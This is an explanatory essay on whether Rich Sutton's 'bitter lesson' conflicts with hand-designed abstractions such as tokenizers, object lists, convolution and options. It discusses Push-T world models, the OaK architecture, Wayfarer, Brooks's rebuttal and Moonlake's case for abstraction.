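# Does the bitter lesson conflict with hand-designed abstractions? Representation choice under scaling

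## Sutton's essay and the choice every model builder faces

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that scale with computation, chiefly search and learning, beat methods built on researchers' knowledge in the long run. The computer scientist Rich Sutton named the claim and gave its best-known defence in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers who accept it still have to use their own knowledge to decide, before training starts, what a system takes as input and what it predicts. For example, they can represent text as bytes or as pieces of words, and a scene as pixels or as a list of objects.

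### One sentence and one scene

The line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", usually credited to the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, is 41 bytes long when written with a plain apostrophe, one byte for each character. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives its length as 11 tokens. A token is one unit of a model's input or output sequence. In language models it is usually a piece of a word, but it can also be a single character, a whole word or a punctuation mark. The token count for the same text varies with the model and the language, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The compression rate is the average number of bytes per token. For this line it is about 3.7, a bit below the four to five that is usual for English.

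A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each unit in its sequence. With the same network, the byte version of the line therefore takes nearly four times as much arithmetic to process, but it gives the model each word's spelling. In OpenAI's example, "Red" at the start of a sentence, "Red" in the middle of one and "red" in the middle of one have three different identification numbers. Nothing in the numbers shows that they are the same word, so the model has to learn that from text.

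The same choice arises with images, which involve many more numbers. Push-T is a small robotics benchmark in which the agent, a dot, has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used colour images of this scene at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. According to the PyPI page for its software package, *gym-pusht*, the simulator can also output the scene as just five numbers: two coordinates for the agent, two for the block, and the block's angle. As a third option, Maes and colleagues trained a network to turn each image into a vector (an ordered list) of 192 numbers, without assigning a meaning to any of them.

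All of these are representations, meaning forms in which a system holds information about its input or the world. They sit at different abstraction levels, meaning that they merge or discard different amounts of raw detail. The five numbers discard nearly everything. If a second block is put on the table, the image changes but the numbers stay the same. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes software that turns old Atari video games into object lists, which can have the same problem. The list for Pong captures the game well, with three moving objects and two score displays, each with a category, a position, a size and a colour. But the lists leave out anything that counts as background, which in Ms. Pac-Man includes the maze. An agent with only the list may have trouble working out where the walls are, so the software supplies the picture as well.

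The five numbers are a built-in abstraction, a representation that designers fix before training. The 192 numbers are a learned abstraction, which the system forms during training under an objective and an architecture that people chose. In Maes and colleagues' system, an encoder network turns the current image into a vector. A predictor network takes that vector and an action, and predicts the vector for the next image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, an error score that is mainly the squared distance between the predicted vector and the one the encoder actually produces for the next image. If the loss were only this distance, the encoder could give every image the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the vectors useless. The researchers therefore added a second term that forces the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud.

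The networks got images and actions, with no labels for blocks or angles, but a linear formula fitted afterwards recovered the block's position from the vector with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with a correlation of 0.90. People still chose the shape of the cloud and the number 192, and decided that the networks should predict vectors, so the representation was only partly learned.

A vector of this kind is a latent state, which is a vector or set of vectors inside a model that represents the situation and is not itself an observation. A merely compressed image fails the stricter test in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), which requires a latent state to summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions.

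A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the latent state as the part that holds whatever the model needs from the past to predict the future. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes among world models those that predict the next observation directly, without explicitly modeling an underlying state. These models estimate $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next observation $o_{t+1}$ given the history $h_t$ and the current action $a_t$.

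### What Sutton argued

Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponential fall in the price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as constant have few ways to improve a system other than adding human knowledge, which is a sensible choice for a single project. But over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

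Sutton concedes that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, for three reasons. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers get attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method so that it makes worse use of computation. Only the third reason counts against a hand-chosen representation that was quick to write and that nobody is attached to.

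Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Training computation is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a common measure of price, the number of operations a chip can do per second for each dollar it costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a similar measure for AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The gains are uneven. Epoch AI found almost none until the middle of 2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

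So the premise still holds. But the computation used to train the leading language models has grown much faster than computation per dollar, fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The periods do not match exactly, but multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in computation per dollar gives about 5, which suggests that most of the growth comes from bigger budgets. Sutton wrote that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", but at the moment that depends on investors at least as much as on chip makers.

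The essay draws its evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded some 20 years later by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that used less of that knowledge and much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In vision, deep networks replaced early systems that looked for edges, generalised cylinders (a scheme for describing solid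 shapes) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches).

Speech and vision bear most directly on representation, since phonemes, edges and SIFT features are built-in abstractions. Chess is the least clear case. Michael Nielsen, who published notes on the essay as a self-described outsider, points out that IBM's 1997 program, Deep Blue, evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One of these, about rooks behind a pawn that might capture, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a pure self-play approach would have lost to it in 1997. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, fits the essay's account far better. Nielsen also complains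 that the essay's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to someone choosing an input format now.

From the histories Sutton draws a pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers enjoy it.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
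4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, so a good early result for an abstraction is what he would expect and is not evidence against him. A fair test has to compare methods over a wide range of computation.

### Space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries

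The dispute over abstractions starts with the last paragraph of Sutton's essay, where he moves from history to advice. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He argues that all of these belong to an outside world of endless complexity, so researchers should not build them in. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity.

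This list is odd after the four histories because objects and space turn up almost everywhere, while most of the knowledge that lost in chess and speech was detailed and specific to its field, such as rules about rooks and pawns. The closest example in the histories is generalised cylinders in vision, which were one particular theory of shape. Extending the lesson to the most general structure in the world is a further step, and it rests mainly on the remark about endless complexity. If the step is sound, the lesson covers the object list for Pong and the five numbers for Push-T, since both are simple ways to think about objects in space.

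Sutton wants systems to have good approximations, provided that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". By that standard, the 192 learned numbers seem acceptable and the five hand-picked ones do not. Tokens are harder to classify because an algorithm usually picks the word pieces from the statistics of a text collection, but people run it once and freeze the result before training begins.

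Convolution is an even harder case. Sutton writes that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and he counts this as progress. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across every part of an image. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how to get one from a general-purpose network by removing parameters and making the rest share their values across positions. This hard-wires locality, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and translation equivariance, the assumption that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. Translation equivariance is a symmetry of space, so one of the essay's success stories has something built in that the essay says to leave out.

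The roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasized convolution in *A Better Lesson*, published about a week after Sutton's essay. He wrote that people design the front end of a convolutional network to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Making the network learn this, he claimed, would increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude, but he gave no measurement. Wilson cites later work in which vision transformers, which don't have translation equivariance built in as a hard constraint, were sometimes more translation equivariant after training than convolutional networks. So a network can learn this symmetry from data, but it remains unclear how much extra data and computation that takes.

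Convolution is a standard example of an inductive bias, which is any assumption that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If ten points lie on a straight line, endless wiggly curves also pass through them, so the data alone don't determine which to choose. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proved that a learner without an inductive bias can do no better than memorise its examples, a result that *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces back to the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction. Even a meta-method therefore needs a bias, and the disagreement has to be about which biases people should supply and how firmly.

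Wilson distinguishes hard biases, which rule solutions out, as convolution does, from soft biases, which keep every solution available but penalise some of them. He compared three ways of fitting a curve to points: a stiff curve, a very flexible one, and a flexible one with larger penalties on its wigglier terms. The penalised curve did at least as well as the other two at every amount of data he tried. It kept up with the stiff curve when data was scarce and with the unpenalised flexible curve when data was plentiful.

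### Measuring the difference

For a language model, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. These losses can't be compared between models whose tokens differ in length, so researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text and report bits per byte. Suppose a token model and a byte model each have a total loss of 33 bits on the Gretzky line. Both have a loss of 0.8 bits per byte, but the byte model would look much better if its result were compared with the token model's 3 bits per token.

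A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and training computation. A simple version uses computation alone:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training computation. $E$ is the floor that the loss cannot go below however much computation is added, $A$ sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. In these terms, the third step of the essay's pattern is a curve that starts low but flattens early, so a curve that starts higher eventually crosses below it.

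Data efficiency is how little training data a method needs to reach a given performance, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. An abstraction can improve one without changing the other. Compared with bytes, tokens cut the arithmetic on the Gretzky line by nearly three quarters, even if the model learns no more from each sentence. The essay's argument depends entirely on the falling price of computation, and defenders of abstraction reply that training data does not get cheaper in the same way. The question is whether choosing what a system takes in and predicts only saves data, or whether it repeats the mistake Sutton described and holds the system back once computation is plentiful.

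## What the bitter lesson rules out

Whether a tokenizer or an object list repeats the mistake Sutton described depends on what his argument forbids. Sutton combines a history, a forecast and some advice, and a reader can accept one of these while rejecting the others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have often built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped at first and later held the systems back. *(historical)*
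2. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, the breakthroughs came from methods that scaled search and learning. *(historical)*
3. Computation will go on getting exponentially cheaper, so these methods will have far more of it to use. *(predictive)*
4. The world is endlessly complex, so any simple scheme that researchers write down for it will eventually fall short. *(predictive)*
5. Researchers should want agents that can make discoveries, not agents that contain what people have already discovered. *(normative)*
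6. Therefore researchers should build in only general methods for finding structure, and leave the structure itself to the agent. *(normative conclusion)*

The history alone doesn't support Sutton's advice to build in only general methods. A company that needs a speech recogniser by next spring can accept his account of the history and still build in phonemes, since he agrees that such knowledge helps at first. He also picked four fields where computation had already won. They make it a reasonable bet that general methods will win elsewhere, but the advice to build in nothing else depends on his claim that the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

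Sutton mostly asserted that claim in 2019, but he has since argued for it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed describe the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, so every agent has to rely on severe approximations. This is convincing, but it applies to learned approximations as much as to hand-written ones. They also argue that the right abstractions depend on the world the agent is in and that nobody can say beforehand what they are, which does favour learning. But the designers of a program that will only ever play Pong have a pretty good idea of which abstractions it needs.

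### Three readings and three test cases

Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, separates two readings of the lesson in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, and Sutton clearly doesn't. He told interviewers at Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. In 2026 he and Javed founded the company Oak Lab, and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

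The lesson can also be read as ruling out only built-in knowledge that learning cannot revise. Sutton doesn't put it this way, but this reading fits his demand that methods, not researchers, should do the searching, because a learner that can overwrite its starting assumptions is still doing the search itself.

None of these readings counts against narrow systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but still argues for specialised AI, because it treats the declining usefulness of domain knowledge as separate from the usefulness of specialisation. For example, a program that learns only Go is extremely narrow, yet it may contain no advice from Go players.

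On the soft reading, using a fixed tokenizer is fine today, although history suggests that something more general will replace it. On the hard reading, the tokenizer should be dispensable, because a model that reads bytes ought to do as well once it is big enough. The revision reading is the strictest here. Training adjusts the network's weights but never the boundaries between tokens, so the model cannot correct a bad split or choose its own units. The damage is limited, since the usual tokenizers are reversible and lose none of the text.

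Convolution is a problem for two of the readings. Training can change what a filter detects but not the rule that the same filter applies at every position, so the revision reading rules convolution out, even though Sutton lists it among the successes. A defender of the hard reading would have to say that convolution only saved some computation, and the vision transformers that learned the same symmetry from data give that view some support. The soft reading fits convolution best, because it is a claim about tendencies and convolution contains far less human knowledge than the edge detectors and shape descriptions it replaced.

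The last case is the rules of Go, which people supply to a self-play program such as AlphaZero. A program that plays only against itself can't work out which moves are legal, however much computation it uses, so the hard reading fails if taken literally. The soft reading holds if "knowledge" means advice on how to play well, which is the kind that was outperformed in Go, and not the definition of the game. Taken literally, the revision reading also rules out supplying the rules, because the program can't change them, but it has no need to, since they are exact and complete.

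The revision reading needs amending, because fixed knowledge does harm only if it is wrong or incomplete somewhere that matters. A reader commenting on Brooks's reply to the essay says the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. The rules of Go meet this condition fully, and convolution meets it to the extent that things look the same wherever they appear in a picture. An object list that leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man fails it. A tokenizer is harder to judge, because its boundaries are rough estimates from word statistics, and only experiments can show how much a wrong boundary hurts performance.

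### Sutton's clarifications in 2026

In May 2026 Sutton posted a 26-word version of the lesson on X. As he recalled it in the interview with Sequoia Capital, researchers should not be distracted by human knowledge, as the field often has been, and should focus on "learning methods that will scale with computation". This is milder than his 2019 conclusion. The problem with distraction is that it wastes time, so a researcher who adds a convolution in an afternoon and moves on has hardly violated this version.

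He also said "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and saw no reason in principle why it has to conflict with learning. He thought the two should work together, but that in practice they have been opposed because people who were fond of existing human knowledge wanted it to win and so played down learning. That explains researchers' psychology, but gives no technical reason why a system with some built-in knowledge should scale badly. He did give a technical reason in the essay, that built-in knowledge complicates methods, but he didn't repeat it in the interview.

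His example about future robots fits the revision reading well. He expects people to copy a robot that has already learned, rather than make every intelligent robot learn from scratch, and to let the copy keep learning. The copy starts with a huge amount of prior knowledge, but the original robot learned all of it, and the copy can still change it.

Sutton's lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the same month is harder to interpret. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said he wanted to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world". He later predicted that future textbooks would include the words "Sure, we should build in some good domain knowledge" but treat agents that grow their own concepts as more important. Perhaps he wants the architecture to contain nothing specific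 to the world but would let a particular agent start with some domain knowledge. If so, five hand-picked numbers for a robot task are an acceptable starting point, provided the agent can later discover that it needs a sixth.

### Abstractions that the agent finds for itself

Sutton has worked for decades on abstraction in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In 1999 he, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published a theory of "options", courses of action that last for many steps and that an agent can choose as if each were a single action. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) write in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an ambitious AI needs "a model of the world that is abstract in state and time". An agent cannot plan a trip one muscle twitch at a time, and Sutton objects only to people,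 rather than the agent, picking the larger units.

His proposal is an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of one of his talks on it, describes a five-step cycle that runs continually. The agent constructs a feature, poses a subtask based on it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of that option, and plans with the model.

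Sutton and colleagues ran the last four steps in a very small world, a grid of 72 squares. An agent has to get from a start in one room, through a hallway, to a goal in another. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in a grey area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. Rewards count for 1% less with every step of delay, so the best route, which goes around the grey area, is worth $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.84.

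A feature is a number that describes something about the agent's situation. This world had one feature per square, equal to 1 when the agent was on that square and 0 otherwise. The agent estimated the value of a state $s$, meaning the reward it could expect from there on, as a weighted sum of the state's features, $\hat v(s) = \sum_i w_i x_i(s)$.

The subtask for feature $x_i$ is to collect as much reward as possible and then stop somewhere good, preferably where $x_i$ is high. The value of stopping in state $s$ is

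$$z_i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

where $\bar w_i$ is a deliberately optimistic weight for the feature. Suppose the feature is "being in the hallway", its current weight is 0 and its optimistic weight is 1. Then stopping in the hallway earns a bonus of 1, and stopping anywhere else earns none.

The solution to the subtask is an option, which consists of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a rule for when to stop. With the weight at 1, the agent learned to walk around the grey area to the hallway. With the weight at 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties, so the agent took the shortest path through them.

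The agent then learns a model of the option, which has two parts. One, $\hat r(x,o)$, predicts how much reward the agent will collect if it follows option $o$ from a situation with features $x$. The other, $\hat n(x,o)$, predicts the features at the moment the option stops, discounted for the time taken. Together they are a world model that skips everything in between. To plan, the agent goes through many situations and moves its estimate of each one's value towards the best that any option or single action offers:

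$$\hat v(x) \leftarrow \max_o \big[\hat r(x,o) + \hat v(\hat n(x,o))\big]$$

With single actions each such calculation looks one square ahead. With the hallway option it looks about a dozen squares ahead.

Planning with this option found the best route much faster than planning with single actions. With an option for the shortest path to the hallway instead, planning was slower than with no option, even though the option's model was accurate. An abstraction can be correct and still waste computation if it describes something the agent should rarely do.

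Sutton and colleagues repeated the test in a grid with four rooms, where each move went in the wrong direction a third of the time. Their options again gave the fastest planning of the four kinds compared. Planning with single actions was much slower but ended up slightly ahead of everything else. They warn that this lead may not mean much, because they measured the agent's estimates of value and not the reward it received. Still, the abstraction helped early and added nothing in the end, which is the bitter lesson's pattern on a tiny scale.

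In these tests, the researchers chose hallways as goals and the agent learned how to reach them. A hallway is one of the simple ways to think about space that Sutton, in his essay, told researchers not to build in. The 2022 paper leaves constructing features to future work, under the name "Oak".

### How much of OaK exists

In OaK, the agent is supposed to close this gap by itself. According to notes by the blogger galtay on Sutton's 2025 talk, the agent generates new features from existing ones, ranks them, and creates a subtask for each of the highest-ranked. It also tracks how useful everything has been so that it can discard what doesn't help. Sutton's ratings of the progress on each part ranged from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

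Continual backprop is one proposed algorithm for producing features. An ordinary neural network starts with random weights, and training gradually reduces their variety. Continual backprop keeps adding units with new random weights, and normal training then shows which are worth keeping. Sutton also wants every weight to have its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts from experience, so that new examples don't overwrite what the network has already learned. According to The Tech, he told an MIT audience that reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet and that this is the main reason he "can't show you large scale examples" of OaK.

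He went further in the interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. He excludes AlphaGo and theorem-proving programs because people gave them the rules of the game or the proof system. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models with "self-discovered abstractions". The narrower claim is easier to defend, since agents that learn a model and practise inside it have existed for years.

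Two systems from 2026 come fairly close to discovering abstractions from their own experience. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, which learns options together with an abstract model of what they do. When its options for a goal stop improving and none works well enough, it prompts a language model for a precondition of the goal and adds that as a new subgoal. The subgoals therefore come from a system trained on human text rather than from the agent's own experience.

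The second system does find its own subgoals, and it finds them from raw pixels. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that plays Atari games. (Machado also co-wrote the 2022 paper.) One of Wayfarer's networks turns each screen into a few numbers, which are trained to change as slowly as possible during play while staying distinct from one another. If two rooms are joined by a narrow door, an agent that wanders at random seldom changes rooms, so the slowest-changing number will be low in one room and high in the other. Wayfarer learns two options for each number, one that raises it and one that lowers it. In the two-room example, the options for the slowest-changing number would take the agent through the door, one in each direction, although nobody told it that doors matter.

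Slow change alone is a poor guide, because a countdown timer also changes slowly and the agent can't affect it. Lintunen and Machado therefore trained the same network to infer, from two screens a few moments apart, which action the agent had taken at the first one. This favours information about things the agent can control. A separate network learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to use a single action.

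Wayfarer played ten games that had been unusually hard for AI, with 200 million frames per run and the same settings for every game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It beat two established agents that learn from a single stream of play without a world model, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains on imagined experience. In shorter runs of 100 million frames, the options made the median 2.51 times as high but the mean only 1.21 times as high.

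In Private Eye, a single option had learned to reach a gun, an important item, after 6% of the training. With single actions, this takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. Options from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where they let it use ropes and ladders and avoid deadly skulls. But neither Wayfarer nor any of the agents it was compared with scored above zero in Pitfall!.

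This is good evidence that an agent can discover useful features, subtasks and options without hand-picked subgoals. Wayfarer doesn't learn models of its options, though, and Lintunen and Machado leave planning with them to future work. It's not obvious that planning would go well, because the options ignore the game's score. When Sutton and colleagues tried similar options in the four rooms, planning was slower than with options that took reward into account. Lintunen and Machado also don't compare results over a wide range of computation, so we can't tell whether the options' advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

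People designed part of Wayfarer's abstraction too. They decided that an agent should focus on things that change slowly and that it can control. These are assumptions about the world, but they are much more general than "look for hallways", and Wayfarer used the same ones for all ten games.

### Brooks's objection that human design only moves

Brooks made the most direct attack on the whole argument. He objected that when a system learns more, what people design changes, but the amount they design doesn't fall.

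One of Brooks's examples was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for self-driving cars misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they can tell the two signs apart by colour, red for stopping and white for speed limits. The link between a pixel's colour and an object's real colour is complicated, and the network had not learned it from tens of millions of images. A bigger and better training set might fix that, but Brooks argued that people who assemble the set and decide on its labels are building in knowledge just as much as if they added a stage that corrects colours. He said the same of network architectures, training procedures and special-purpose chips that suit only one type of network. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

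Brooks's forecast about hardware has not held up. He cited reports that the time for computation on a single chip to double was stretching from one year to twenty, but computation per dollar, which Sutton's argument depends on, is still growing far faster than that. Brooks also contrasted the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers needed with the 20 watts of a human brain. Sutton himself, along with Javed, now says he wants to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could be plausible in five to ten years.

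The best answer to Brooks is that some human work stays useful across more tasks and as computation grows. A better learning algorithm helps with many tasks and gives better results with more computation even if nobody changes it again, whereas a colour-correction stage helps with vision and stays as good as its designers made it. Sutton has such algorithms in mind when he welcomes fancy algorithms that scale. Peike Li suggests on his blog that each layer of human input "gets absorbed by the layer above". Learned features have replaced hand-made ones, and people now work on architectures and training methods. If Li is right, human design does move, as Brooks said, but only towards greater generality. Li admits that the process has stalled at architectures. In the last three years, he writes, nothing has displaced the transformer at equal computation.

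The answer works less well for training data. People have to collect and check data for each new task, and cheaper chips do little to reduce that work. Rogers's "loophole" is the same point applied to the human text behind language models. Javed makes nearly the same complaint about synthetic data in the Sequoia Capital interview, asking who would generate it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. So Sutton's side agrees with Brooks that people do a lot of hidden work, but disagrees about the remedy. Brooks would build in knowledge wherever that is cheaper, while Sutton and Javed want agents that gather their own experience.

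A hand-chosen representation falls partly on each side of this distinction. A tokenizer resembles a general tool because people build it once and use it for every text a model reads, but a computer a thousand times faster would not make it any better.

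## The argument that choosing an abstraction is not hand-engineering

Some researchers who build abstractions into their systems say they still accept the bitter lesson. Chris Manning, a Stanford professor known for his work on language processing, and Fan-yun Sun, a co-founder of the startup Moonlake, argued this in an April 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Moonlake*. They had made part of the case a month earlier in *Towards Efficient World Models*, an article they wrote with the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow.

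Moonlake makes interactive worlds, mainly games so far. Its model reasons about what a world needs, then builds it with tools such as a game engine, the software that handles a game's motion, collisions and rules. Rivals such as Google's Genie 3 generate the world as video instead.

### Predicting the next byte of everything

Sun said it was "just false" that people who use abstraction don't believe in the bitter lesson. His argument depends on the unstated premise that any system trained to predict has to predict some unit. Computers can store text, images, video and audio as bytes, so the approach most faithful to the lesson would be to train one model to predict the next byte of everything. Sun objects to the scale and computation this would take. Designers therefore have to start from something more abstract, and he and his colleagues keep discussing which level of abstraction is right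 today.

Manning gave two reasons why starting from pixels is so inefficient. First, a world model has to predict what an action will change, but videos from the internet don't record anyone's actions, and he said no one had established that a system could infer them at any scale. Second, people designed language to carry meaning in every word. A writer can simply call someone a condescending professor, whereas a system that starts from pixels needs orders of magnitude more data and processing to reach that description. Manning accepted that enough video might eventually solve the problem, but he expects much faster progress from starting at a higher level of abstraction.

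Researchers have already tried the approach that Sun used as an analogy. *Beyond Language Models* (2024) proposed next-byte prediction for binary data in general, and *Kairos* (2026) describes a single byte model for text, images, video, audio and lidar (distance measurements made with a laser). Its vocabulary consists of the 256 possible byte values and 34 special markers. But people still made many decisions about the input. They fed in images row by row, as red, green and blue values, with a marker after each row. They split each audio sample into two bytes and put a marker after every 16,000 samples. A separate label indicates which kind of byte is at each position, and an optional setting discards three of every four audio samples. This supports Sun's unstated premise, since even a byte model has units and an order that somebody picked.

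He is also right about the drawback. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) describes byte models trained to answer questions about pictures. Pixel values made up more than 99.9% of the input, so the researchers tried several other ways of writing the images as bytes to reduce the overload.

However, Sutton asked only that methods, not researchers, do the searching, which doesn't require a next-byte model. A system can read raw data and still form larger units for itself, as Maes and colleagues' network did with Push-T. So even if predicting every byte takes too much compute to be practical, it doesn't follow that people should choose the abstraction level.

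### Five orders of magnitude

Manning claims that a system might work with "five orders of magnitude less data" (100,000 times less) than one that works purely from pixels. He called this a bet and cited no experiment for it in the interview.

Counting bytes easily gives a ratio of that size. Suppose a camera films a five-second bowling throw at 30 frames a second, with images as large as the Push-T ones. Uncompressed, the video is about 22.6 million bytes. The sentence "The ball hit the front pin and eight pins fell" is 46 bytes, or about 490,000 times shorter. But most pixels closely resemble their neighbours and the same pixels a frame earlier, so a model doesn't have to learn each one separately. Byte counts also don't measure how many throws each system has to see before it predicts equally well, which is the comparison that matters.

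Some recent experiments support the direction of Manning's claim. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that learns unfamiliar games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while playing them. It uses a language model to keep two records of each game, a plain-language description in terms of objects and a Python program that predicts what will happen. The system cleared 20 of 25 games, and a score that compares its use of actions with a human's rose from 1.5% for the language model alone to 78.4%. That gain reflects the whole system, so a comparison with a version that has only the program gives a better indication of what the objects contribute. The full system needed significantly fewer actions, fewer rounds of program writing and fewer tokens early in learning, when Sutton would expect an abstraction to help.

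*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared objects with pixels more directly, by adding objects to a world model that had learned from pixels alone. The new version did significantly better on a set of Atari games with a tight limit on practice. Its objects came from a segmentation network, which divides an image into separate things, and people had to annotate a few frames to show which things mattered.

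Both systems had less to learn because they used models that had already been trained. The segmentation network had trained on other images, and the language model in *OPINE-World* had trained on a great deal of text about objects. Someone who wants to learn one new game quickly can ignore that earlier data, but someone who wants to know how much data intelligence requires has to count it. Manning's figure is ambiguous in the same way, because he didn't say whether the system that needs less data may start with a trained language model.

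Moonlake also has a commercial interest in the claim. Goodfellow (2026) disclosed that he advises the company when he shared the March article. Moonlake AI's launch post reported $28 million in seed funding and called the market potential "absurdly large". This doesn't make the figure wrong, but a figure this large needs experimental support, and Manning thinks experiments in this area are hard to design. He said that success in game design means a designer can produce what they imagine in a reasonable time, which is very difficult to turn into a benchmark.

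### A throw in a bowling alley

In the interview, Sun gave the example of a bowling game. To learn to bowl, he said, you need to know that the ball makes the pins fall and that the score depends on how many do. You can't practise with a model that captures only what bowling looks like. According to DeepTech's *Two Stanford PhDs bring alternative world models* (2026), Moonlake's system built such a game in ten stages, including physics, collision detection, scoring and sound.

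Suppose two models must predict which pins a bowling ball will knock over. One gets the video, which has 150,528 numbers per frame. The other gets a list of the ball's position, the position and tilt of each of the ten pins, and the score, which takes 54 numbers per frame, about 2,800 times fewer. Manning and Sun would favour the list, but their argument for it combines several points that are better treated separately.

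The list sets the units of prediction but doesn't specify how pins fall. Like the first model, the second still has to learn from examples that a pin can knock over its neighbour. If the designers added a rule that a pin falls whenever it tilts by more than ten degrees, they would be dictating content as well, which is closer to what chess researchers did with their rules about rooks. Sun's defence works well for a list with learned behaviour, but less well for Moonlake's actual bowling game, because the people who wrote the physics engine had already supplied the laws of motion. The separation between units and content isn't perfectly clean either, since treating a pin as one item assumes that it never breaks.

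A shorter list reduces the arithmetic for every frame, even if the model needs to watch just as many throws. Learning from fewer throws saves data but can require extra computation. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent trained with a world model took 102,000 real steps in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, while a standard method took 150,000 and ended with a lower success rate. But running and training the world model required additional GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The bowling list also requires extra computation if it comes from a camera, because another network has to find the pins in every frame.

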